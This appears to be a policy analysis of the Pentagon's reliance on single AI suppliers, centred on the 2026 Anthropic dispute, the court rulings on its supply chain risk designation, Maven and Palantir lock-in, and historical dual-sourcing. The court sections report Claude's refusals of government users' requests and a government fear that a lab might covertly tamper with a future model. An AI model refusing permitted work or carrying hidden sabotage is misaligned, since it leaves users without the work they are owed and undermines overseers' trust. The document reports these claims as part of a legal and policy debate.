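The Pentagon's bargaining power over a frontier lab depends partly on how much the lab needs its money. Anthropic's two-year agreement was worth up to $200 million, or at most $100 million a year. By late 2026, the leading labs had revenues in the tens of billions of dollars a year. For a lab with $20 billion in revenue, $100 million is 0.5 per cent. PBS reported in February 2026 that Anthropic could afford to lose the contract. Labs also earn defence money through integrators and other agencies, so they could lose more than the value of such an agreement, but probably not enough to give the Pentagon much financial leverage.

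The Pentagon therefore gains little power over the price or terms just by threatening to take its business elsewhere. It has more commercial leverage over Palantir, which has much less revenue than the leading labs. Toh and Ayoub put Palantir's defence contracts at $903 million in fiscal year 2025, at least nine times the yearly value of the Anthropic agreement.

Governments also have powers that other customers lack. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept an "all lawful uses" clause. If it refused, he said, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the department's partners, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without its restrictions. Losing customers who also do business with the military could cost Anthropic far more than losing the contract.

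Whether this was hold-up depends on which deal is meant. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon had always contained the two disputed restrictions, so the Pentagon was asking for new terms on the Claude models already in service. But the talks had begun over a new deployment on GenAI.mil, where the two sides had not yet agreed to anything. The government thought Anthropic was the one applying pressure, and Trump accused it of trying to "strong-arm" the department into obeying its terms of service. A senior official had told Axios that disentangling the military from Claude would be very painful and that the company would "pay a price" for forcing the Pentagon to do it (*Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment*, 2026).

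### When the supplier leaves: Project Maven

A supplier may also leave for reasons that have little to do with money. Google was an early partner in Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, beginning with image recognition. Thousands of Google employees protested, and the company withdrew in 2018. It did so even though it expected the contract, which its executives had described as worth only $9 million, to grow to $250 million a year (The Intercept, 2018).

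Project Maven survived when the Pentagon lost the help of Google, a leading AI company. CSIS says that Palantir stepped in soon afterwards and has been the project's main industry partner since. But Palantir may not have replaced Google alone. Poulson (2023), in *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool*, points out that Amazon and Microsoft received at least $50 million for work on Maven, and that public records do not make their later roles clear. Google was probably easier to replace because several companies were already involved.

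Palantir would be much harder to replace today. In 2023 the Pentagon bought its software for the Maven Smart System in a $13 million deal without competition. Poulson quotes the official justification that competing systems would need "dozens, if not hundreds, of additional data integrations". The Pentagon had already paid for Palantir's earlier Maven work, including under a $91.2 million contract. The integrations Palantir had built over the years became a reason not to invite competitors, and each further contract let it build more.

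The contracts then grew quickly. In 2024 Palantir won another award without competition, worth up to $480 million over five years, according to Breaking Defense's *New contract expands Maven AI’s users ‘from hundreds to thousands’ worldwide* (2024). The ceiling on its Maven contracts passed $1 billion in May 2025. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that the Maven Smart System become a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the Pentagon's budget.

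Withdrawals often come with some warning. Google's employees protested publicly, and Anthropic put its restrictions in writing. A ministry can watch for signs like these and ask for a contract that includes a notice period and help moving to another supplier. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered the Pentagon such help if it preferred to replace Claude, but a ministry should not have to count on an offer like that.

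### Dependence on the integrator and the cloud

Different parties own different parts of the Maven Smart System. Toh and Mullins say that Palantir owns the platform and licenses it to the US military and its allies, although taxpayers funded its development. Palantir also operates the system's data environment, which the Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO, calls "government-owned". The Department of War's *CDAO Announces New Approach to Scaling Data, Analytics and AI Capabilities* set out an approach called Open DAGIR, under which the government keeps its data and companies keep their intellectual property. Defense Daily reported that the government would own the data and the infrastructure that holds it, but would buy licences for finished applications such as the Maven Smart System.

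If Palantir withdrew or the two sides could not agree on a new licence, the Pentagon would still have its data but could lose the software that turns the data into a usable map of the battlefield, along with the workflows users had built in it.

Changing labs does not reduce dependence on Palantir. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said in October 2026 that the Pentagon had replaced Claude with no operational impact, and that people building AI applications could now choose among models from xAI, OpenAI, Google and others. He added that the ability to switch models was driving Palantir's commercial growth (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Easier switching within Palantir's software makes each lab less important and gives users more reason to stay with Palantir.

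Palantir designed the software so that others could add to it. In 2024 the Pentagon gave the company a separate agreement worth $33 million to bring other companies' and the government's own tools into the Maven data environment. This makes it easier to replace individual tools, but not the platform that connects them.

The old alternatives are also disappearing. Croxton (2026) reports in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* that the Pentagon's AI chief said Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data. If nobody maintains those systems, the military has nothing to return to. A ministry can check for this by asking which older systems still run, who can operate them, and whether they receive current data.

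Cloud companies can be just as hard to leave. The Pentagon signed up Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in 2022 under a shared cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, but a particular system may still depend on one of them. Toh and Mullins cite a custom Navy cloud that the Navy could not move off Microsoft's Azure service without rebuilding it. A ministry that uses two labs' models on the same cloud would also have less protection than it might expect, because one failure could remove both.

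Pentagon officials seem aware of the problem. Rand Waldron, a vice president at Oracle, said they were asking cloud companies to make their services work together. Oracle has an interest in this, since it wants to win customers from larger rivals. A ministry can test whether it could leave its cloud supplier by trying to move one working application, with its data and security settings, to another cloud.

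### Losing the expertise to choose

A ministry that depends on one supplier can lose its own skills even if the contract stays the same. When the supplier designs the system, prepares the data and fixes faults, the ministry needs fewer staff who understand this work, and those who do may leave for better-paid jobs. Eventually the ministry may struggle to write requirements for a competitor or to tell whether the current supplier's price is fair.

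Toh and Mullins argue that the US military has limited capacity to oversee its AI because it mostly rents the technology. Toh and Ayoub question whether the Pentagon can get the data it needs to check how well privately owned systems perform. A ministry that cannot measure performance will find it hard to show that a rival supplier would do better.

Buying AI can also build expertise. One US official told Vincent of a rule requiring employees to run every piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in, partly to force them to learn. This teaches them to use models, which will help with almost any supplier, but not to run the underlying systems or plan a move to a new supplier.

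To find out what the ministry has lost, managers could switch off the supplier's product for a day and see which tasks staff can still do and how long those tasks take. They could also ask their own engineers to connect a new data source without the supplier's help.

### The case for a single supplier

Depending on one supplier can still be the right choice. The strongest evidence for this concerns the benefits of deep integration. CSIS cites an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System. Its targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the Iraq war. An exercise is easier than a war, so the saving in staff may be smaller in wartime, but even a fraction of it would be large.

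Much of the gain comes from putting all the data in one place. Drew Cukor, Maven's founding director, recalled that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. Splitting the work among several platforms could make analysts spend more time gathering data again. This is a stronger reason to use one platform than to use one lab, because analysts can share a map while using different models.

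Hiring a single supplier is also quicker. NATO took six months to buy its own version of Maven without a competition, one of the fastest procurements in its history, according to Rozouvan's *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven*. A competition might have found a better product, but it would probably have taken longer, and nine NATO countries were already using Maven. In a crisis, having a good system this year may be worth more than waiting two years for a better one.

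Security is also a reasonable argument for using one supplier. Each additional supplier needs staff with clearances and puts more software on secret networks, which the government has to test and an enemy could attack. But when there is only one supplier, a flaw in its product affects every user. A ministry with few skilled testers may be safer examining one product thoroughly than four superficially, while a ministry with enough testers gains more from having several suppliers.

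Single suppliers can be cheaper too. In 2025 the Army merged 75 Palantir contracts into one agreement worth up to $10 billion over ten years, which should reduce paperwork and may bring volume discounts. The ministry also avoids paying to keep an alternative ready. If that cost 6 a year in the earlier calculation and s were 20, keeping a second source would lose money, because the choice is worth only 5. However, a discount at signing can disappear at renewal, when the supplier knows how much it would cost the ministry to leave. A fair comparison has to cover the whole period the ministry expects to use the system, including the price it may have to pay once its alternatives are gone.

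## The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

Google withdrew from Project Maven in 2018, but in 2026 the government ended its use of Claude while Anthropic was still offering to supply the model with two restrictions. The Pentagon says the company refused a term the military needed. Anthropic says the government punished it for speaking out. Two federal courts have since reached opposite conclusions about whether the government acted lawfully.

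### How the talks broke down

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon also used Claude Gov from March 2025, and the agreement worth up to $200 million followed in July. In August Anthropic and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole government, announced a deal to offer Claude Gov to all three branches. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon had not identified any supply chain risk from Anthropic before 2 March 2026.

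The dispute began in autumn 2025 over the new deployment on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. From December to early March, the Pentagon's Emil Michael and Anthropic's Dario Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language.

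Amodei wrote in January that the limits reflected what Anthropic knew about how its models fail, and that he was not second-guessing the military's expertise. But the company also said that dropping the limits would contradict its deeply held values. Better models or more testing might have resolved the concern about failures, but not the objection based on values.

Michael said in a court declaration that, at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its red lines. He took this to mean that Anthropic was claiming a role in approving operations. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, described it as an offer to permit exceptions and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other say in operations. Whatever Anthropic meant, the offer would be of little use to a commander who had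 only minutes to act.

By January both sides were arguing in public. Hegseth ordered the "any lawful use" clause and said the Pentagon would not use models that "won't allow you to fight wars". Amodei published an essay calling for a hard line against AI abuses within democracies, and gave the New York Times an interview on the subject in February.

Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, described the meeting to the court, and the government did not dispute her account. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that no supplier would ever hold a veto over the department. He ended with the ultimatum that Anthropic accept all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on 27 February or face either designation as a supply chain risk or compulsion under the Defense Production Act. According to Heck, he said nothing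 about the models being unsafe or insecure.

Amodei wrote in a public statement on 26 February that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. He added that Anthropic had never objected to any particular operation.

### The ban and the designation

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help during that time.

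Hegseth went further in a post a little over an hour later. He told the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this ban would have stopped an aircraft maker from using Claude to answer customers' questions about civilian planes. Anthropic would have to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

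The paperwork came afterwards. Michael finished a four-page memorandum on the risk on Monday 2 March, Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice the next day. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told all its components to remove Anthropic's products from their systems within 180 days, by 1 September. The order also applied to defence industry contracts.

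The talks continued even then, and on 4 March Michael sent Amodei updated contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here". Lin found it hard to reconcile the email with Michael's memorandum, which had called Anthropic hostile and the threat unacceptable. The government argued that it would not have kept negotiating if it had wanted to punish the company for its public statements. The email may simply mean that the Pentagon wanted the clause more than it wanted to be rid of Anthropic. That would make sense as a bargaining position, but it is hard to reconcile with suspecting the company of sabotage.

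Civilian agencies moved faster than the Pentagon. GSA immediately suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI service, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude. The next day, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected a request to authorise it. Within about a week, the Treasury had removed Claude, leaders at Homeland Security had called for firewall blocks, and the National Nuclear Security Administration had sent Anthropic stop-work orders.

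### The government's case

The government argues that officials who answer to voters should decide whether to carry out a lawful operation, and that the tools should work when they do. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration's policies, defended this view in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but he objects to a company remaining a supplier of critical AI while reserving control over lawful military uses.

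A contract with two exceptions can cause trouble even if nobody breaches it, because someone has to decide whether a new surveillance program counts as "mass" surveillance, or whether a drone that picks among targets chosen by a human is autonomous. If the Pentagon and Anthropic interpret these terms differently, officers may hesitate to rely on Claude when they need it.

The Pentagon believed this had already begun to happen. Michael wrote that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of Claude in active military operations, although the existing contract clearly allowed that use. In a later declaration, he said an Anthropic executive had made the comment to a software vendor supporting the operation.

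Opacity makes the problem worse. Nobody can read a model's weights and list everything it will do, so testers have to give it sample tasks and watch how it responds. They cannot test every situation a war might produce. Anthropic also replaces its models often, so approving one gives little assurance about the next. At the D.C. Circuit hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas told Anthropic's lawyer that AI three months later would be "totally different", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

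All the leading labs' models are opaque, so a buyer has to rely partly on the seller's good faith. Michael wrote that Anthropic had lost the Pentagon's trust by insisting on limits beyond the law, claiming an approval role, using private talks for its own publicity, and questioning a live operation. The government feared that a company with such strong views might quietly train them into a future model.

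The Pentagon also argued that it would not be enough to stop buying Claude, because its ordinary purchasing powers would not deal adequately with Anthropic as a subcontractor, when its model might be part of another company's product. This is probably the best practical argument for a designation, since Claude had reached the military through Palantir. However, Lin noted that Michael's memorandum did not include this argument, and that existing rules already restrict subcontracts with companies the government has barred.

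### Anthropic's case

Anthropic warned that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous killing, that surveillance law had gaps, and that the model might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. "All lawful uses" is a weak limit if the law doesn't yet address what AI can do.

Anthropic also denied having any means of interfering. Lin found it undisputed that the company had no technical way to enforce its usage policy and could not monitor or reach a deployed copy of Claude. So if the Pentagon had used Claude for something forbidden, Anthropic might never have known. By the summer, the government had dropped its claim about a shutdown during an operation and was arguing that the company might "poison" a future version.

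The Pentagon had some protection against that too, because it tests each new model and decides when to install it. If it distrusted a new version of Claude, it could keep the old one or switch to a competitor's model. The government offered no evidence that the tests would miss deliberate tampering, although it is hard to prove that any test would catch everything.

Before the ban, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the use of its tools in the disputed operation. Michael did not identify anything the company had done to stop it.

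Anthropic also argued that the punishment went far beyond what the risk could justify. It had offered to help with the switch to another supplier, but the President barred it from every agency, including those with no national security role, and Hegseth tried to cut it off from the military's commercial partners. Anthropic estimated that the measures together would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted the company because they were worried about being associated with it.

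Lin agreed with Anthropic that Hegseth's two threats were hard to reconcile, because one treated the company as essential and the other as a danger. They are not strictly contradictory, since a state can badly need a part from a supplier it distrusts. But if the Pentagon really feared that Anthropic would sabotage its software, it would be strange to force the company to build it.

### Two laws and two courts

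Hegseth used two laws at once. Both require him to find in writing that excluding the supplier is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. They differ in other ways:

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate it |
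| What the law protects | National security systems | Covered information technology products and the information on them |
| Warning to the supplier | The statute does not require one | Required first, unless an urgent national security interest justifies a delay |
| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in California | The D.C. Circuit, the only court that can review the exclusion |
| Result | Unlawful (27 August) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September) |

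Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March. Lin suspended the presidential ban, Hegseth's post and the § 3252 designation on 26 March, while leaving the Pentagon free to move to other suppliers. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the § 4713 designation. Krumins and Ligon quote the court comparing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judges managing how the military gets vital AI during a war. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche called the ruling "a resounding victory for military readiness", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. But the ruling decided only whether the designation would stay in force during the case, which the judges agreed to hear quickly.

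The Pentagon reaffirmed the designation on 3 June. Foretek (2026) reported in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* that Anthropic then filed a second petition as a precaution, and the court joined it to the first.

### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. On free speech, she found that the company's public criticism was a substantial reason for the government's actions. This was supported by Michael's memorandum, which listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. The restrictions themselves had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret clearance.

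The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin did not accept this. The government had also told her that it feared tampering whatever the contract said, which implied that it would have designated Anthropic even if the company had signed.

She also held that the Pentagon had denied Anthropic due process by giving it no chance to respond first. A conversation about how Claude works might have cleared up the mistaken belief that Anthropic could control deployed copies.

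Lin read § 3252 as aimed at covert acts such as hidden malicious code. Congress passed the statute in 2010 out of concern about attacks through global supply chains, and the Pentagon's 2012 instructions referred to foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". Anthropic had been open about its position. Lin wrote that an IT supplier does not become an adversary by asking probing questions or stubbornly insisting on contract terms.

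The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Its rules call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. The law requires Hegseth's letters to Congress to discuss less intrusive measures, but they did not discuss any. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with the company.

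Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers. On another claim, she ruled for five agencies, including NASA and the Department of Health and Human Services, because they had taken only interim steps. She also stressed that the Pentagon could choose another AI supplier and lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion, which Rao joined. They held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a security risk in the continued use of Claude. Their main reason was that Anthropic trains restrictions into the model. Some are specific, such as a ban on helping make biological weapons, and others come from a written "constitution" of principles and values. More than once, these restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. These refusals and the disagreement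 over a military operation abroad left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed.

The majority found no breach of due process, because the Pentagon notified Anthropic promptly and then gave it a fair chance to contest the exclusion. The majority also rejected the free speech claim. In its view, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting more AI regulation.

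Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had said she saw no evidence of maliciousness and called the designation "a spectacular overreach". According to Krumins and Ligon's case summary, she argued in dissent that Anthropic *did* fall within the law's definition of a supply chain risk. That is probably an error, since it would mean she agreed with the majority on this question.

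### Why the courts disagreed

Some of the disagreement comes from the statutes. Section 4713 covers "any person", which is much broader than "an adversary", so a court could find that it applies to Anthropic without calling the company an adversary. In urgent cases, it also expressly allows the Pentagon to act first and hear the supplier afterwards.

Section 4713 still requires the feared act to be sabotage, the malicious addition of an unwanted function, data extraction or some other manipulation. A model that openly refuses certain requests looks more like a product with known limits. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words point to different threats. The majority's reading does have a practical appeal, because a model that refuses to help in the middle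 of a battle leaves soldiers in the same trouble whether or not its maker meant harm.

The two courts also looked at different government actions. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing Claude's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain. Lin was also judging a government-wide ban and an attempted boycott, which are much harder to explain as precautions for military computers.

Lin and the majority also disagreed about Claude's refusals. Lin discussed only one incident, the 2025 refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and nothing in the record before her suggested malice or even negligence. The majority saw refusals as a sign of how Claude might behave in a war.

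Lin's finding that Anthropic couldn't enforce its usage policy is consistent with the majority's point about training, because Anthropic can influence a deployed model only through the training it does before delivery. Suppose an analyst asks Claude to combine location data on thousands of Americans. If the model has learned to refuse, it may do so without anyone at Anthropic knowing, but if it complies, Anthropic cannot stop it.

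This gives the Pentagon a reason to test for refusals on its own tasks, and perhaps to ask for a version that refuses less, which is partly what Claude Gov was for. It is a weaker reason to single out Anthropic, because other labs also train their models to refuse some requests.

The free speech rulings are the hardest to reconcile. Both courts had to decide why the Pentagon acted. One saw retaliation and the other saw an ordinary contract dispute, and no difference between the statutes can explain that disagreement.

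### Where the cases stand

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Former CIA director and defence secretary Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

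The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear it, because in three major cases since 2018 the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and the full court could rehear the case without overturning the ruling.

In California, Lin refused to delay her permanent injunction by even a week. The government had appealed her earlier temporary injunction to the Ninth Circuit in April, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

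Together, the rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it, but they do not let the government enforce the wider ban. A defence contractor can still use Claude for unrelated commercial work, and a civilian agency can buy it, though no court has ordered any agency to do so.

### Removing Claude

The removal did not follow the 180-day schedule. After Lin's March order, the administration let government staff and contractors keep using Claude, according to National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic*. Michael said Maven stopped using Claude well before the 1 September deadline, but on 10 September the Pentagon was still moving other classified work off Claude and expected to finish by October.

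The six-month phase-out in effect exempted the Pentagon, which had called Claude dangerous, from its own ban. Anthropic pointed out in court that the Pentagon was contradicting itself by requiring the company to keep supplying Claude while forbidding other contractors to use it. The Pentagon could reasonably answer that some risks are worth bearing for six months but not indefinitely, and that removing the model overnight during a war would have been more dangerous.

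The replacements came mostly from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Users complained early on, but Michael and Palantir both later called the switch a success. Neither gave figures on speed or accuracy before and after it.

Contractors had a harder time knowing what to do. Trade associations told Lin's court about terminated contracts, frozen partnerships and members who had to re-engineer their products. Some companies were selling the government products that included work Claude had helped produce, and had no clear guidance on whether they had to replace that work. Outside defence, one Anthropic partner switched to a competitor's model for a Food and Drug Administration contract.

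Meanwhile, the government wanted Anthropic's next model. On 7 April the company announced that it would offer Mythos, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, for defensive cybersecurity work. Ten days later, Amodei discussed possible cooperation with senior White House officials. According to news reports that Lin cited, NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying Mythos around then, while the White House budget office prepared rules for other agencies to use it.

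Lin thought this was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. The government gave her no evidence to explain the apparent inconsistency, though it might reply that checking software for flaws is less risky than helping to run a war, since staff can verify each flaw the model reports.

### Dependence and the decision to exclude

The break is good evidence of the burden a military faces in changing models, but weak evidence that suppliers are likely to cut a military off, because Anthropic did not withdraw. The Pentagon could have kept Claude while it prepared alternatives if it had accepted the two restrictions.

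The Pentagon would say that accepting the restrictions was the real danger. It gave up the option of using Claude to keep the option of using its AI for anything lawful. Whether that was a good trade depends on how likely it was to need Claude for the two forbidden uses, and on whether another supplier could have handled those uses while Claude did the rest. The restrictions had applied since 2024, and Lin's record includes no military operation that they stopped.

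The military's dependence on Claude did make the exclusion harder to carry out, because it had few approved alternatives on its classified networks and could not drop Claude at once. It would have had to do similar work to rebuild prompts and get other models approved if Anthropic had gone bankrupt or fallen behind its competitors.

The way the government chose to act caused other problems. Civilian agencies cut off Claude within days, although they, unlike the Pentagon, had not found that it posed a risk. Companies with no role in classified work wondered whether they could keep using it. A second model on every secret network would have made the military's transition easier but would not have spared those agencies and companies the disruption.

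## What a second supplier protects against

The Pentagon paid for second suppliers long before it bought language models. It has done so for fighter engines, rockets and cloud computing, at prices ranging from almost nothing to billions of dollars.

### Fighter engines

In the 1970s the US Air Force's F-15 and F-16 fighters both used Pratt & Whitney's F100 engine. It stalled and wore out parts more often than expected, and the Air Force had no other engine to buy. In 1979 the Air Force began paying General Electric to turn a bomber engine into a rival. From 1984 the two companies competed every year for shares of the order. General Electric won orders for 120 of the first 160 engines and Pratt & Whitney won the other 40, which kept both production lines open for the next round.

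The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, reviewed the results in *Analysis of Costs for the Joint Strike Fighter Engine Program* (2007). According to Air Force data, the saving was about 21 per cent of the engines' lifetime cost. That figure comes from comparing actual costs with a forecast of what they would otherwise have been, so the true saving is uncertain.

The competition let the Air Force change engine supplier for next year's F-16s but not for those already flying. The two engines needed different air intakes, so an aircraft built for one could not easily take the other. But with a second supplier, a fault in one engine would no longer ground every F-16.

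The F-35 fighter nearly had two engine suppliers as well. Congress funded an engine from General Electric and Rolls-Royce as an alternative to Pratt & Whitney's. The Pentagon tried for years to drop it and succeeded in 2011, after the government had spent about $3 billion on it. The Pentagon estimated that finishing it would cost another $2.9 billion.

Studies disagreed about whether the second engine would have paid for itself. The GAO estimated in 2007 that competition would have to save 10.3 to 12.3 per cent to recover the extra investment, and considered this realistic given what had happened in the 1980s. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, concluded the same year that production savings would have to reach about 40 per cent, far more than past competitions had achieved. RAND's earlier estimate was 30 per cent. The percentage needed depends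 heavily on whether the companies also compete for decades of maintenance, because the saving then applies to much more spending.

These break-even figures leave out the value of insurance. In July 2014 the Pentagon grounded its whole F-35 fleet for nearly two weeks after an engine caught fire. If the fleet had used two types of engine, some of the aircraft could probably have kept flying.

A second AI lab should be much cheaper than a second engine. The government had to pay to develop the engine, but commercial customers have already paid for most of a rival lab's model. A ministry has to pay only to approve the model, connect it and keep it ready.

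### Rockets

In the early 1980s the United States planned to launch most of its military satellites on the space shuttle. In January 1986 the shuttle *Challenger* broke apart, and in April one of the remaining Titan rockets exploded. For a while the country could hardly launch its largest satellites.

A law passed in 2003, 10 U.S.C. § 2273, makes it US policy to have at least two launch vehicles, or families of them, that can carry any national security payload, but it doesn't require them to come from different companies. In 2006 Boeing and Lockheed Martin, which made the two rockets then in use, merged their launch businesses into United Launch Alliance (ULA). The Pentagon now bought both rockets from one seller, and paid it roughly $1 billion a year to stay ready, on top of the price of launches. One of the rockets also used a Russian engine, which became a serious problem when Russia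 annexed Crimea in 2014.

The Air Force approved SpaceX's Falcon 9 for these missions in 2015. The next year SpaceX won a contract to launch a navigation satellite for $82.7 million, about 40 per cent cheaper by the Air Force's estimate. When ULA's new Vulcan rocket later ran years behind schedule, the Space Force moved several navigation satellites to Falcon 9 and launched the first within months. It could do this because SpaceX was already approved and flying regularly.

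In April 2025 the Space Force divided 54 future missions among three companies. SpaceX was to fly 28 for $5.9 billion, ULA 19 for $5.4 billion and Blue Origin seven for $2.4 billion. At SpaceX's average price per mission, all 54 would have cost about $2.3 billion less. That difference is only a rough measure of what the extra suppliers cost, because the missions differ and SpaceX might have charged more without rivals.

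### Cloud computing

The Pentagon's JEDI contract was meant to give one company up to $10 billion of cloud work over ten years. Officials argued that a single provider would be simpler and that choosing among several for each order would cause delays. Microsoft won in October 2019. Amazon sued, alleging interference by President Trump, and a judge halted the work in February 2020. The Pentagon cancelled the contract in July 2021.

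In December 2022, the Pentagon replaced JEDI, the cloud contract it had awarded to Microsoft alone, with the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), which it awarded to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The Pentagon committed no money at signing and pays for individual orders. The single award was supposed to be faster, but it gave the losers a strong reason to fight in court, and the Pentagon had no working alternative until more than three years after the Microsoft award.

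Having four contracts doesn't make any one system easy to move, as the Navy found with its custom cloud on Microsoft Azure. Even so, Oracle's Rand Waldron sees JWCC and a similar contract as blueprints for how the government will buy AI, according to Defense One.

### The agreements of May 2026

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to put their AI on its classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, the start-up Reflection, and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, the maker of the Grok models. It added Oracle a few hours later. The Pentagon said the agreements covered "lawful operational use" on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, and promised an architecture that "prevents AI vendor lock".

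Soon afterwards, Emil Michael said the Pentagon would "never again" be "single-threaded with any one model". He had told CNBC on the day of the announcement that relying on any one partner was irresponsible.

The announcement came before all the backups were in place. Breaking Defense reported that some companies already had contracts while others were still settling the details. The Pentagon did not say when the models would be available or what it was paying.

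The eight companies also do different jobs. Michael described them as a mix of open-source developers, makers of proprietary models, and infrastructure companies. Oracle can host another company's model, but it cannot replace OpenAI if OpenAI withdraws. The agreements include two of the three American companies that make the strongest models, OpenAI and Google, but not Anthropic.

A second model is a backup only if it has been tested on the same job and staff can switch to it. Waldron expects separate models for writing code, analysing data, managing supplies and targeting. Michael likewise said in September that each model suits different missions. If Grok does one job and ChatGPT another, the Pentagon has two suppliers but no backup for either job.

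The Pentagon's unclassified platform, GenAI.mil, shows how long adding suppliers can take. It opened in December 2025 with only Google's Gemini, although officials said other models would soon follow. It had almost 1.7 million users by July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). OpenAI expected to join in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*), but ChatGPT and Grok, both approved for Impact Level 5, arrived on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). The platform therefore still relied on one lab for almost four months after Michael's promise.

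### The presidential memorandum

On 5 June President Trump made it policy for all national security agencies to use several suppliers. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells them to draw on "diverse suppliers", large and small, and to use either commercial or open-source AI. They may customise models or develop their own where security or the mission rules out a commercial product.

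The dependence on Claude grew under both Biden and Trump, since the Pentagon started using Claude Gov two months into Trump's second term. The memorandum, however, blames previous administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors", and the White House's *Fact Sheet* blames the Biden memorandum that the new one replaced.

Another provision requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary has the "capability" to prevent the use of an AI system the military depends on, to disable or degrade it, or to change it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies can do this through contract clauses "or other means".

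A contract clause alone can't remove that capability from a supplier that runs the model on its own servers. A copy of the model on a classified network comes much closer to meeting the requirement, though the supplier can still withhold its next model.

The memorandum also tells agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. This includes work done as a subcontractor. An agency can end a contract for default if the supplier fails to perform, or for convenience without having to show fault.

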